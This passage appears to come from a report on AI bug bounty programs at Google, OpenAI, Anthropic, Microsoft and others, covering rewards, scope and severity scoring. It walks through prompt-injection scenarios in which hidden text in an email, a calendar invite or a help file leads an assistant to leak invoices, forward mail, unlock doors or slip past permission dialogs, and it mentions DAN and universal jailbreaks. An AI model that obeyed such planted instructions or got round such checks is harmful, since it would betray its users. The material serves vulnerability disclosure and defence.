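Google also sorts its products into three tiers. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the flagship tier consists of the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core applications of Workspace, Google's office suite, such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes AI features in the less central Workspace applications, in AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models, and in Jules, a coding agent. The last tier, "other", covers most other AI features in Google products. The email assistant would be in the flagship tier if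 it were part of Gmail.

### Eight categories and their prices

The table has eight categories of attack, coded S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The letters probably stand for security and abuse, since Google combined its rewards for the two. SecurityWeek reported the amounts for the two best-paid categories. The $5,000 limits come from *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. They are in the flagship column because flagship products earn the most. The news site VPNHub reported the $100 reward. All the amounts are from October 2025, and a dash means these reports give no figure.

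| Category | What the attacker does | Flagship | Standard | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 | $15,000 | – |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting, convincing fake content on a Google site for other users | $5,000 | – | – |
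| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 | – | – |
| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to a victim's AI environment | $5,000 | – | – |
| Access control bypass | Gets at data that access controls should protect | – | – | – |
| Unauthorized product use | Turns on server-side features without permission | – | – | – |
| Cross-user denial of service | Stops a product working for another user, in a lasting way | – | $100 | – |

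In the email example, the theft of the invoice is sensitive data exfiltration and would earn $15,000. If the white text instead made the assistant create a rule forwarding all future mail to the stranger, the attack would be a rogue action worth $20,000, because it changes the settings of the owner's account in a way that obviously affects its security. The two attacks earn different amounts only in flagship products. In the standard tier, both earn $15,000.

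The bigger drop is from $15,000 to $5,000 or less, and which side of it a flaw falls on can depend on whether the leaked data counts as "sensitive". An injection that makes the assistant leak another user's invoice belongs in the second row, but one that leaks only the color that user chose for her inbox is probably an access control bypass. A researcher could receive over $10,000 less than she expected if Google's panel considers the data less sensitive than she does.

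To count as phishing enablement, an attack must inject HTML, the code that web pages use, into a Google-branded site. The injected HTML must persist and appear to other users, and the page must not carry a warning that users wrote its content. The panel must also find the attack convincing. A fake sign-in box that stays on a Google page could meet all of these conditions, but false bank details in a private email summary would meet few of them.

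Context manipulation covers a longer-lasting version of the same fraud. Suppose the stranger's email tells the assistant to remember that the supplier has moved to a new bank. The assistant saves this in its notes and gives the false details every time the owner asks. Microsoft found this kind of attack, called memory poisoning, in links with pre-filled prompts, and Google could pay up to $5,000 for a report of it. A one-time false summary leaves nothing saved in the assistant, so it has no obvious category, though the owner might lose just as much money.

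Google's $5,000 price for model theft is also low, given that Microsoft rates such theft critical and Google said in 2023 that protecting its models was a high priority. One possible reason is that model theft mainly harms Google, while the two best-paid categories involve harm to users.

Unlike Microsoft's table, Google's categories, as the press described them, do not separate attacks that need a click from those that need none. To count as data exfiltration, a leak must happen without the user's approval. The owner who clicks "View full invoice" has not approved sending the details to a stranger, so the attack could still earn $15,000. The panel would decide, and under the older rules it could pay less for flaws that needed unusual user interaction.

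### Whether prompt injection counts

Press reports contradicted each other on whether Google's program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine reported that prompt injections were out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. TechRadar counted prompt injection among the flaws the program covers, and SQ Magazine listed it as one of the severe threats the program targets.

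The confusion comes from treating prompt injection, a method of attack, as a kind of result. Google considers reports about content unsuited to a bounty and excludes them. This exclusion covers reports of typical direct injections, such as one that makes a chatbot answer in rhyme.

By contrast, Google's own examples of attacks it wants reported use indirect injection. According to OODA Loop, one attack makes Google Home, Google's system for controlling household devices, unlock a door. Another makes the AI summarize all of a person's email and send the summary to the attacker, which is very close to the invoice theft. Génération-NT's *IA : un bug bounty de Google avec jusqu'à 30 000 $* gives the same two examples.

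In the door attack, a stranger could send the victim a calendar invitation whose description contains an instruction to open the door. When the victim later asks Gemini what is on for the day, Gemini reads the description and treats the instruction as the victim's request. Gemini already has the victim's permission to control the lock, so it opens the door.

The German news site heise, in *Google*, describes a similar attack, in which a manipulated calendar entry opens smart shutters and switches lights on or off. Heise counts attacks that merely do something undesirable as unauthorized actions, but Google's definition of rogue actions, as quoted by TechRadar, requires "a clear security impact". Opening the shutters of an empty house might meet that condition, though it is less clear that switching off a lamp would.

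Whether an injection is direct or indirect is therefore a useful but not conclusive guide to scope. The rude email summary comes from an indirect injection but is still a content issue. A direct injection could count if its result is in the table. For example, a user might persuade an assistant to reveal the model's parameters, or to switch on a feature she has not paid for, which sounds like unauthorized product use. A researcher can check whether an injection is in scope by looking for its result among the eight categories.

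### From a base reward to a payment

The amounts in the table are base rewards. Google adjusts them for the quality of the report and the novelty of the finding, using multipliers from its general rules. In February 2025, the quality multipliers ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

Suppose a researcher finds the attack that makes Gmail's assistant forward all future mail, for which the base reward is $20,000. If she sent Google two lines and a screenshot, leaving the engineers to work out how the attack happened, she would earn half the base reward, or $10,000. With a clear report and working steps, she would earn the full $20,000. With an exceptional report that explained the root cause and proposed a fix, she would earn 1.5 times the base reward, or $30,000.

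This is also the most that Google said it would pay for a single AI report, so the novelty bonus cannot simply be added to it. Either Google caps the two multipliers together at 1.5, or it has lowered the quality multiplier since February 2025. If there is a cap, an exceptional report earns no more for a new kind of attack than for a familiar one, and the novelty bonus helps most when a report is good but not exceptional. That could matter for AI flaws, because an outsider can propose a patch more easily for a web page than for a model.

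The multipliers can affect the reward more than the choice of product does. For a rogue action, an exceptional report in a standard product such as Jules would earn $22,500, while an ordinary report in Gmail would earn $20,000. The multipliers do less to close the gap between categories of attack. The best possible report of model theft would earn $7,500, the same as a poor report of sensitive data exfiltration from Gmail. Google also reduces the reward for a poor report much less than Microsoft does for an incomplete one, which is normally cut by 90%.

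Researchers can donate their award to charity, and Google offers to double the donation. A maximum award of $30,000 could become a $60,000 donation.

### The panel that pays the higher award

Google's abuse and security programs had separate reward tables, and one flaw could fit both. When Google announced the AI program, it said a single panel would review all reports and pay the highest reward possible across both tables.

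Suppose a researcher gets an assistant to plant HTML on a Google page. The HTML shows visitors a fake sign-in box, which is phishing enablement and pays up to $5,000 in a flagship product. It also copies each visitor's private documents to an outside address, which is sensitive data exfiltration, worth $15,000. Google's panel would pay $15,000, even if the researcher had noticed only the sign-in box and reported phishing. It would not normally add the two amounts, since both results have the same cause. The older abuse rules allowed the panel to decide that one report contained several bugs, so two unrelated defects in one report might earn two rewards.

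This arrangement protects researchers who choose the wrong category, and it removes a reason to argue about whether an AI flaw is abuse or security. Researchers and the panel can still disagree about the facts. If the panel doubts that the HTML can copy private documents, for example, the best available category is phishing.

### What became of the 2023 rules

The October 2025 program has no category for training data extraction. It fits best under sensitive data exfiltration, since a model that outputs someone's home address has leaked sensitive information without that person's approval. If Google agrees, the reward could reach $15,000, slightly more than the old maximum of $13,337. Google might instead reserve that category for data an attacker takes from a victim's account, as in its email summary example. A researcher could still submit the finding, because the published categories are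 not a complete list of what qualifies.

The old rule excluding public records probably still applies in practice, because a model that reproduces a page from an open website has leaked nothing sensitive, and no other category fits.

Poisoning has also lost its own category, but the outcome is almost the same as under the 2023 rule. Google already required that a poisoned model change a victim's account or data, and an attack that does so with a clear security impact now counts as a rogue action. Google would pay for the result, so poisoning doesn't need a separate rule. The attack with the patterned glasses would also count as a rogue action if Google regarded the camera as generative AI and the open door as a change to someone's account, though both are doubtful.

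The most important loss would be the rule on decisions about victims that are based on false output. None of the eight categories clearly covers these decisions, unless the false output persists and so counts as context manipulation. The heise report of the launch still listed injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account, in nearly the same words as the 2023 criteria, but it did not mention the rule about decisions. If Google has dropped that rule, its position is now similar to Microsoft's, and an injection that deceives a person once may earn no reward from either company.

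### Changes in 2026

The October 2025 prices are the latest reported for Google's AI table. The company's widely reported rule changes of 2026 concerned its other programs. In March 2026, TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* noted that the company had added reward categories for AI flaws in its Chrome browser. Chrome has its own bounty program, so a researcher who finds an injection in one of the browser's AI features may need to check Chrome's rules first.

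In May 2026 Google changed its Android and Chrome rewards to favor kinds of flaw that automated tools struggle to find. *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a new maximum of $1.5 million for a zero-click attack that takes over a Pixel phone, including its security chip, and keeps control of it. That is fifty times the maximum for an AI report. In November, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reported a new top reward for flaws in Google's cloud service that give an attacker full administrative control.

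In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its program for open source software after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

A change to Google's disclosure policy could make the panel's decisions easier to predict. Google already lets researchers publish once it has had time to fix a flaw. According to *Expanding Transparency*, Google will also publish reports itself if they arrive on or after December 1, 2026 and earn $10,000 or more from the general program. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after telling the researcher about the reward. Researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits, and reports from special events are exempt.

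The announcement mentions only the general program. If Google applied the same threshold to AI reports, it would publish most of the rogue actions and data exfiltration reports it paid for. It would not publish a poor report of data exfiltration from Gmail, which earns $7,500, or any report of phishing enablement, model theft or context manipulation, since even the best of these earn at most $7,500.

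## OpenAI, Anthropic and others: general severity levels with AI scope rules

OpenAI and Anthropic rate AI flaws on a general severity scale and use scope rules to decide which ones qualify. OpenAI runs its bounty program on Bugcrowd and Anthropic uses HackerOne, and both platforms offer clients a severity scale to start from.

### Bugcrowd's taxonomy

Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy gives each common type of flaw a baseline priority, from P1 (most serious) to P5 (informational). Bugcrowd starts with the impact that the industry generally attributes to the flaw, then considers how often its clients accept such reports, what priority they usually give them and which flaws they often exclude. The baseline therefore partly reflects what companies have been willing to pay for. Bugcrowd's staff discuss changes at a weekly meeting, and each client decides the final priority in its own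 program.

The taxonomy gained a category for AI in version 1.12, in December 2023. Bugcrowd's *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing* lists four entries:

| Entry | Baseline | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | P1 | An attacker's prompt makes the model behave maliciously |
| Output handling | P1 | Another application accepts the model's output without checking it |
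| Training data poisoning | P1 | An attacker's input influences the model for harmful purposes |
| Excessive agency | P2 | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its makers intended |

Output handling is the least obvious of the four. Suppose the email assistant displays its summaries on a web page that runs any code they contain. A stranger who gets the assistant to copy code into a summary can then run that code in the owner's browser. The fix is to make the page display summaries as plain text, so this flaw is much closer to an ordinary web flaw than the other three are.

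The invoice theft fits two entries. It is a prompt injection (P1), but the researcher could also report it as excessive agency (P2), because the assistant can email strangers without asking its owner. In a program that pays by priority, the choice would affect her award. Data leaks have no AI entry of their own because Bugcrowd already had a category for disclosed secrets.

Bugcrowd, unlike Microsoft, gave prompt injection the same rating whatever the result. Its definition included jailbreaks such as "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a prompt that tells a chatbot to play a character with no rules. Read literally, the entry gives a chatbot that swears after a DAN prompt the same top priority as an assistant that leaks a company's invoices.

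The 2023 priorities may no longer apply, because Bugcrowd has revised the taxonomy several times since. Version 1.14 added types of data bias in AI systems, according to Bugcrowd. In March 2026, version 1.18 introduced suggested CVSS scores for clients who opt in, according to Bugcrowd's *Changelogs*. Bugcrowd's *VRT Update (1.19.1)*, from July 2026, lists changes related to company networks and servers, not AI.

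### CVSS on HackerOne

HackerOne lets its clients pick a severity level directly or work it out with a CVSS calculator. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, a score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. The score combines how easy an attack is with how much harm it does. When the harm stays within the vulnerable component, the formulas are

ease = 8.22 × *reach* × *complexity* × *privileges* × *interaction*

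harm = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

where *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data is still correct) and availability. The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

In the invoice theft, the attacker works over the internet (0.85), the attack is simple (0.77), the attacker needs no account (0.85) and the owner doesn't click anything (0.85). Ease is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The attack causes a high loss of confidentiality (0.56) and no other loss, so harm is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5, a high severity.

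Small changes in how staff describe the attack can change the score considerably:

| Attack on the email assistant | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice leaves without a click | 7.5 | High |
| Same attack, with the mailbox treated as a separate system from the assistant | 8.6 | High |
| Same as the first, but the owner has to click a link | 6.5 | Medium |
| Same as the first, but staff call the attack complex because it sometimes fails | 5.9 | Medium |
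| Summary gives false bank details | 5.3 | Medium |
| Summary is rude | 5.3 | Medium |

The second row uses a different formula, which CVSS applies when an attack does harm outside the vulnerable component. A language model and the mailbox it reads could arguably count as one component or two.

The score in the fourth row depends on how staff treat the model's randomness. Under CVSS, an attack is complex when it depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. That randomness is arguably such a condition, though the attacker can get around it by sending more emails. One scorer might therefore give an unreliable injection 7.5 and another 5.9, and both could defend their scores.

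The last two rows assume that staff treat each altered summary as a limited loss of integrity. CVSS can score the false bank details, which Microsoft's table leaves without a severity level. But it gives a rude summary the same score, because it measures whether an attacker can change data, regardless of the content. A company that scored every odd output this way would owe bounties for many harmless ones, so it needs a scope rule to exclude them first.

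### OpenAI's security bounty

In the July 2024 rules of its older program, the security bounty, OpenAI promised a detailed explanation to any researcher whose finding it rated below Bugcrowd's baseline. It also said it aimed to let researchers publish within 90 days of a report.

OpenAI has raised its awards in two stages. The program opened in 2023 with rewards from $200 for low-severity findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones, according to OpenAI's *Bug Bounty Program*. In March 2025 the maximum rose to $100,000, as ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025) reported. That increase applied only to exceptional findings, which few researchers make. The November 2026 changes also raised awards for more typical findings. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

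As of November 2026, OpenAI pays a base award of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the developer platform. The base award for an exceptional critical finding is up to $100,000, and bonuses can add 72%, for a total of up to $172,000. One bonus multiplies the award for high-quality reports. Another depends on the researcher's place in a five-tier loyalty program, which favors people who report regularly over a specialist who reports one good prompt injection.

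OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still waiting for an award and promised to make up the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. Without that promise, a researcher who reported a flaw promptly in October would have earned less than one who kept the same flaw secret for a few weeks.

AI flaws qualify for these awards only under a narrow scope rule. OpenAI excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they also had a "directly verifiable" security impact on a service in the program. The exclusions covered getting the model to write malicious code or explain how to do bad things. They also named DAN prompts, even though Bugcrowd's taxonomy had given these as an example of a P1 flaw, its highest priority.

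The requirement for verifiable impact also applies to output that a model makes up. If a user tells ChatGPT to act as a company server and print its password file, the model may produce a convincing list of names and passwords that belong to nobody. OpenAI's rules excluded such results, including cases where the model pretends to be a computer and to run code.

ChatGPT can also run real code, which makes these reports harder to judge. It does so in a sandbox, an environment separate from OpenAI's other systems, and running code there is a feature. Researchers who thought they had escaped the sandbox had to include the system information in their report. If it showed a particular kernel version from 2016, or if the username was "sandbox", they were still inside.

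An injection that steals an invoice can pass the test, because the researcher can show the invoice arriving in her second mailbox. Training data extraction is harder to fit in, because the stolen record is itself the content of a response. Under the rules, researchers could separately submit academic papers on model safety or on the disclosure of training data or model weights, which OpenAI might reward "in some very limited cases". The rules contained no reward amounts for such papers and no mention of poisoning.

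### OpenAI's safety bounty

OpenAI's security bounty did not clearly cover a hijacked agent that does harm without any defect in the surrounding software. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened the Safety Bug Bounty for abuse risks that might not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The program covers three groups of flaws.

The first group covers agents, which are products that take actions for a user, such as browsing or sending mail. Its main entry is third-party prompt injection, in which an indirect injection makes a victim's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful. A second entry covers forbidden actions by an agent on OpenAI's own website at scale, which might include opening thousands of accounts. Another covers other harmful actions if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. The group includes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting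 models to outside tools. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the group also includes OpenAI's Atlas browser, Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services.

The second group covers OpenAI's proprietary information, including responses that reveal such information about a model's reasoning. Microsoft, by contrast, excludes reports of leaked system prompts. OpenAI's wording seems broad enough to include a leak of model weights, but the announcement does not mention them.

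The third group covers the signals OpenAI uses to tell honest accounts from abusive ones. It includes methods that let a banned spammer open a new account, but methods that let users reach features or data beyond their permissions belong in the security bounty.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* lists the general conditions that all these reports must meet. The flaw must be a design or implementation issue in an active product, an attacker must be able to use it to cause material harm, and there must be clear steps that would address it. OpenAI said it could not reward requests for general product improvements.

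The condition about a fix is hard to meet for prompt injection, since nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from following instructions in text that it should only read. A researcher could instead propose a change to the product around the model. For example, the email assistant could ask its owner before it sends an attachment to a new address. The model would be just as easy to fool, but it couldn't send the invoice without the owner's approval.

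OpenAI asks that a hijack work at least half the time, but doesn't say in its announcement how many attempts a researcher has to make. With few attempts, the result depends heavily on luck. If an attack's true success rate is 40%, there is about a 37% chance that it will work at least five times in ten attempts and appear to meet the threshold. If the true rate is 60%, there is about a 17% chance that it will work fewer than five times in ten and appear to fail. With fifty attempts, these chances fall to about 10% and 6%.

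The researcher can choose how many attempts to make and stop when the result looks good. OpenAI's staff would repeat the attack and might see a lower success rate, either by chance or because the model had changed. A careful report would give the number of attempts, the number of successes and the date.

According to SecurityWeek, the program paid up to $7,500 in March 2026 for high-severity flaws if researchers could reproduce them consistently and gave clear steps for reducing the risk. OpenAI has discretion over every amount. Pogorelec's account of the November increases covers only the security bounty.

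### Moving a report between the two

OpenAI moves reports between its two programs "depending on scope and ownership", which is easy because both run on Bugcrowd. Since August 2025, Bugcrowd clients have been able to move a new or triaged report to another program without asking the researcher to resubmit it. Bugcrowd automatically gives the researcher access to the new program, although she may have to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

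The move can greatly change the award. The invoice theft closely matches the safety program's entry on third-party prompt injection, where the last reported maximum was $7,500. The theft also has a verifiable security impact, and if OpenAI's security staff accepted it as a critical flaw in a core product, the base award could reach $30,000. Google has promised that its panel will pay the higher of two possible rewards in this situation, but OpenAI's announcement includes no such promise.

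A researcher can improve her chances by explaining what the attacker gains. If an attacker's email makes the agent reveal a login token, he can open the owner's account, which gives him access beyond his permissions. Under OpenAI's announcement, that kind of issue belongs in the security bounty. If the email causes the agent to make an unwanted purchase, the attacker gains no access, and the safety bounty fits better.

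Neither program pays for ordinary jailbreaks. The safety program excludes, for example, rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through separate private programs. In July, it raised the reward in one of these, on biological risks, to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

### Anthropic's bounty

Anthropic opened its security bounty to the public in May 2026. Awards range from $100 to $10,000, depending on which of four severity levels the flaw falls into and whether the product is core or non-core. An older program for reporting flaws has closed, and Anthropic now directs its users to the bounty.

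In its policy of May 7, 2026, Anthropic limits the program to flaws in its "infrastructure and code" and excludes issues with the content of a model's responses, including jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements. It asks people to email those issues instead, and pays for some jailbreaks under a separate scheme, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The policy does not mention prompt injection, so researchers have to work out for themselves whether one is in scope.

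The policy's notes on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give the best indication of how the company separates vulnerabilities from issues with a model's response. Claude Code works on a developer's own computer and normally shows a dialog box before it runs a command. A stranger could add a line to a project's help file telling the agent to upload the developer's passwords. If the agent reads the line and asks for permission to run the command, the developer can refuse, and Anthropic would probably treat this as an issue with the model's response. But if the stranger has disguised the command so that no box appears, the flaw is in the code that decides when to ask. Anthropic treats ways around the box as vulnerabilities.

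Such a report might still earn nothing, even if it describes a new way past the dialog box. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and only once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. In May 2026 it was working on a general fix for flaws that bypass the box. It still welcomed reports of such flaws, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Researchers can't see beforehand what the fix will cover.

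The second note concerns a mode in which Claude Code edits files in the current folder without asking. Other software on the computer may later run those files. For example, the line in the help file could make the agent add a harmful command to a script that the developer's tools run an hour later. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. The rule is easy to apply, but many developers probably turn on the mode to save time without realizing that text in a help file could exploit it.

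For an email assistant built by Anthropic, the researcher would have to argue by analogy. The assistant has no dialog box to bypass, but sending an invoice to a stranger is an action, not just a response, and she could say that the product's code should have blocked the message. Training data extraction would be harder to argue for, because the leaked record appears in a response and the policy makes no exception for sensitive content. Someone who broke into a server and copied or altered a model there would clearly have found a flaw in Anthropic's infrastructure.

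The policy's list of exclusions adds some uncertainty because it includes account takeovers, which many companies count among the most serious results of an attack. The entry mentions guessing other people's passwords, so Anthropic may have intended it mainly for that. Read literally, though, it could also exclude an injection that gives a stranger control of a victim's account. All the exclusions are subject to Anthropic's discretion.

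The award for an in-scope report depends on its severity and the product. The policy doesn't define the four severity levels or explain how staff should score an attack that works only some of the time. New features that Anthropic releases as a beta or research preview count as non-core products for their first month. AI companies often release agent features this way, so the lower rates apply when outsiders have had the least time to test them. OpenAI took the opposite approach in November 2026, when it announced short campaigns that pay extra to people who test newly launched features.

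Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to add a warning to its documentation without changing any code. Such warnings could become a common response to prompt injection, since a company that can't prevent an attack can still tell users which files they shouldn't let the agent read.

The policy also accounts for flaws that may affect several companies, such as a hidden instruction that works on both Claude and a competitor's assistant. Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organizations, but they need its written confirmation before revealing details of a flaw in its own products.

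### Rules at GitHub, Adobe and 0DIN

Other companies have added AI rules to existing programs. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that vendors' policies tended to cover technical flaws, whereas most public incidents involved unsafe content. GitHub and Adobe focus on technical flaws but differ in how interested they are in prompt injection reports.

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, says in *Raising the bar* that prompt injection through content a user chose to feed to an AI tool is generally not a failure of GitHub's security, because the user decided to trust that content. It applies the same reasoning to a developer who downloads a project and runs the harmful code inside it. GitHub does want reports of attacks that get past a real security control and don't require users to actively trust malicious content.

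Suppose a developer asks an AI tool to summarize all the open issues in her project, and a stranger has posted one that contains a hidden instruction. GitHub might reject a report of this attack because it lists issues among the things users must decide whether to trust. The researcher could answer that the developer asked for a summary and didn't choose that particular issue. GitHub also expects people to review content before they interact with it, but a summary is useful mainly because it saves them from reading everything, and they can't review an instruction they can't see.

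GitHub has a practical reason to draw the line there, since it hosts more than 600 million repositories and cannot promise that all of them are safe. It also said that reports without a demonstrated security impact had increased sharply. Researchers whose reports lead only to small improvements in code or documentation now receive GitHub merchandise instead of money. Submitting a report in a category that GitHub has already listed as ineligible may hurt a researcher's standing on HackerOne.

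Adobe added an "AI Bonus Tier" to its existing bounty to attract AI researchers with higher pay. The tier offers up to $15,000 for the most serious critical flaws in certain AI features, including the assistants in Acrobat, Express and Photoshop, and the Firefly image and video models. Adobe lists prompt injection and model abuse among the flaws of interest and has a separate list of AI exclusions. The tier began with web applications, and Adobe planned to extend it to mobile and desktop products during the year.

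Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a program called 0DIN that buys reports of flaws in generative AI products, including other companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists price levels of $500, $2,500, $5,000 and $15,000. A prompt injection counts as a flaw in an application only if it lets the attacker read, write or execute something without permission. If it affects only the model's output, 0DIN handles it as a jailbreak, under its rules for models.

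Under this test, stealing the invoice through the email assistant is an unauthorized read, for which 0DIN offers $1,000 to $5,000. An injection that creates a rule forwarding all future mail to the stranger is an unauthorized write. False bank details in a summary change only the output, so 0DIN would assess them under the same heading as chatbot profanity.

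## Why content-safety bypasses are mostly unrated, and where they are paid for

Most public bounties pay nothing for a content-safety bypass, whether the model swore at a pupil or helped someone with a weapon. Vendors give mainly practical reasons for excluding these bypasses. Two of these vendors, Anthropic and OpenAI, pay tens of thousands of dollars for certain jailbreaks through private programs.

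### Google's case for exclusion

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) gives the fullest explanation. Google's staff wrote that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. They found it hard to tell whether one jailbreak duplicates another, which matters because Google pays the first person to report a flaw. They also thought any model might have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping all of them could be impossible.

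The point about the user's own session fits a pupil who gets a homework helper to swear, since she asked for it and nobody else saw it. It fits weapons badly, because a user who gets a chatbot's help with a chemical weapon is the attacker, and his victims may never have used the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for vendors and governments. Both find jailbreaks themselves, so they have a stake in how vendors treat such reports.

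Google normally pays once per root cause, but duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify because two can use the same idea with almost entirely different wording. Google would have to either pay for every rewording or turn away researchers whose methods might be new.

There is also some evidence that jailbreaks are plentiful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that combined simple, already public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in two of four leading models. A vendor that paid $15,000 for each of 100 such findings would owe $1.5 million and might still have a vulnerable model. But the other two models evidently held up better, which suggests the number of jailbreaks depends partly on the vendor's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point to methods that let engineers block a whole class of jailbreaks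 after seeing a few examples. If those methods work well, a vendor could reasonably pay for the first example of each class and refuse the rest.

Google's staff had trouble reproducing AI flaws too, even from a well-written report with a clear video. When an attempt failed, they could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the result appeared only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, someone who tried 50 times would still have a 60% chance of never seeing it. The difficulty of reproducing results is a weaker reason to exclude jailbreaks in particular, because prompt injections are just as erratic and Google pays for those that do enough harm.

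Researchers kept asking Google to include jailbreaks. In 2024 Google made no promises about scope but planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognize duplicates. The separate AI program it opened in October 2025 still excluded them. SecurityWeek quoted Google as saying that a reward program is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asked people to report such issues through its products' feedback features, with details of the model and the context.

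Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote another reason from Google, which is that fixing these issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A bounty pays one person for one finding, so a company that wants to know how often its chatbot gives hateful answers would learn more from thousands of ordinary users. Feedback from inside the product can also record which model produced an answer, the kind of information Google's staff lacked when they tried to reproduce reports.

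The feedback features are much less useful to someone with a dangerous jailbreak to report. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but they received no acknowledgement and could not track the report. A separate form for legal complaints warns that completing it does not guarantee any action. Neither channel let them describe the method behind the answer, so an engineer could see one bad answer without learning that the same method would produce hundreds.

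### Microsoft's content categories

Microsoft publishes much more detail about the content it wants to hear about. As of June 2026, Microsoft's AI severity table had a separate part for content-related issues with eleven categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) harm
- information integrity
- election integrity
- sexual content
- hate speech
- self-harm
- inciting violence
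- inappropriate language
- fairness
- malicious uses
- child sexual exploitation and abuse material

Microsoft staff class each content report as in or out of scope for investigation and give it no severity level. Microsoft investigates the reports that are in scope but generally pays no bounty for them. Whether a report is in scope depends mostly on whether the problem is in a finished service that the public can use or that Microsoft has built into a product.

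Microsoft staff also consider context, including how detailed the response was, whether the information was already available, and how the user interacted with the model. Suppose one pupil spends an hour coaxing a single swear word out of a homework helper, while another asks it for help with fractions and gets a paragraph of abuse. Both count as inappropriate language, but Microsoft would have more reason to investigate the second.

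Two of the categories are defined partly by whether the information is already public. CBRN content counts only if it demonstrates information that is not readily available to the public. Malicious-use content must significantly reduce the effort, expertise or resources that a harmful activity takes, particularly if it reveals or synthesizes material that is not widely available. Hate speech has no such condition, which is sensible because a slur is harmful even though everyone already knows the word.

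An availability test is hard to apply when a chatbot sorts and organizes public information. Suppose forty forum posts explain how to open a certain bicycle lock, and half are wrong. A chatbot that picks out the correct steps and puts them in order reveals nothing new, but it saves a thief a lot of time. Microsoft's wording on malicious uses can cover this case because it mentions synthesis and effort. A strict reading of Google's 2023 rule on answers already online would rule out a report of it.

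The false bank details in the email assistant's summary do not clearly fit any of Microsoft's listed categories. The information integrity category requires an intent to deceive or manipulate "public understanding", but the stranger wants to deceive one person. Microsoft says that its categories are not exhaustive, so staff could still investigate.

Without severity levels, a researcher cannot tell from the table whether Microsoft would address an answer about weapons before a rude one, though presumably it would. Microsoft says the arrangement applies "at this stage" and that reports on safety and societal harm help it revise the table, so it may add levels later.

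Microsoft's security team does not accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to the reporting features in its products or to its Report a Concern page. The table gives no reason, but the law is a likely one. Possessing or sending such images is a crime in many countries, and a normal bounty report requires the researcher to produce the result, save it as evidence and send it to the vendor. The refusal therefore probably does not reflect how serious Microsoft considers the content.

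### Private bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI's public safety program excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI directs researchers who look for them to its private campaigns. OpenAI may still consider, case by case, flaws that could lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

The private bounties avoid most of the difficulties that Google described. The vendor chooses a field in which an answer could endanger many people and writes a fixed list of harmful questions. A jailbreak succeeds only if it gets the model to answer them. Staff consider the impact when they choose the list, so they don't have to estimate it for each report. If the vendor pays only the first winner, it pays nothing for duplicates or later jailbreaks.

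| Date of terms | Vendor and target | Test for the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, unreleased safeguards | Answers to a set number of questions (ten in practice) | $15,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | One prompt that gets answers to ten questions | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | One prompt that gets answers to ten questions | $25,000 |
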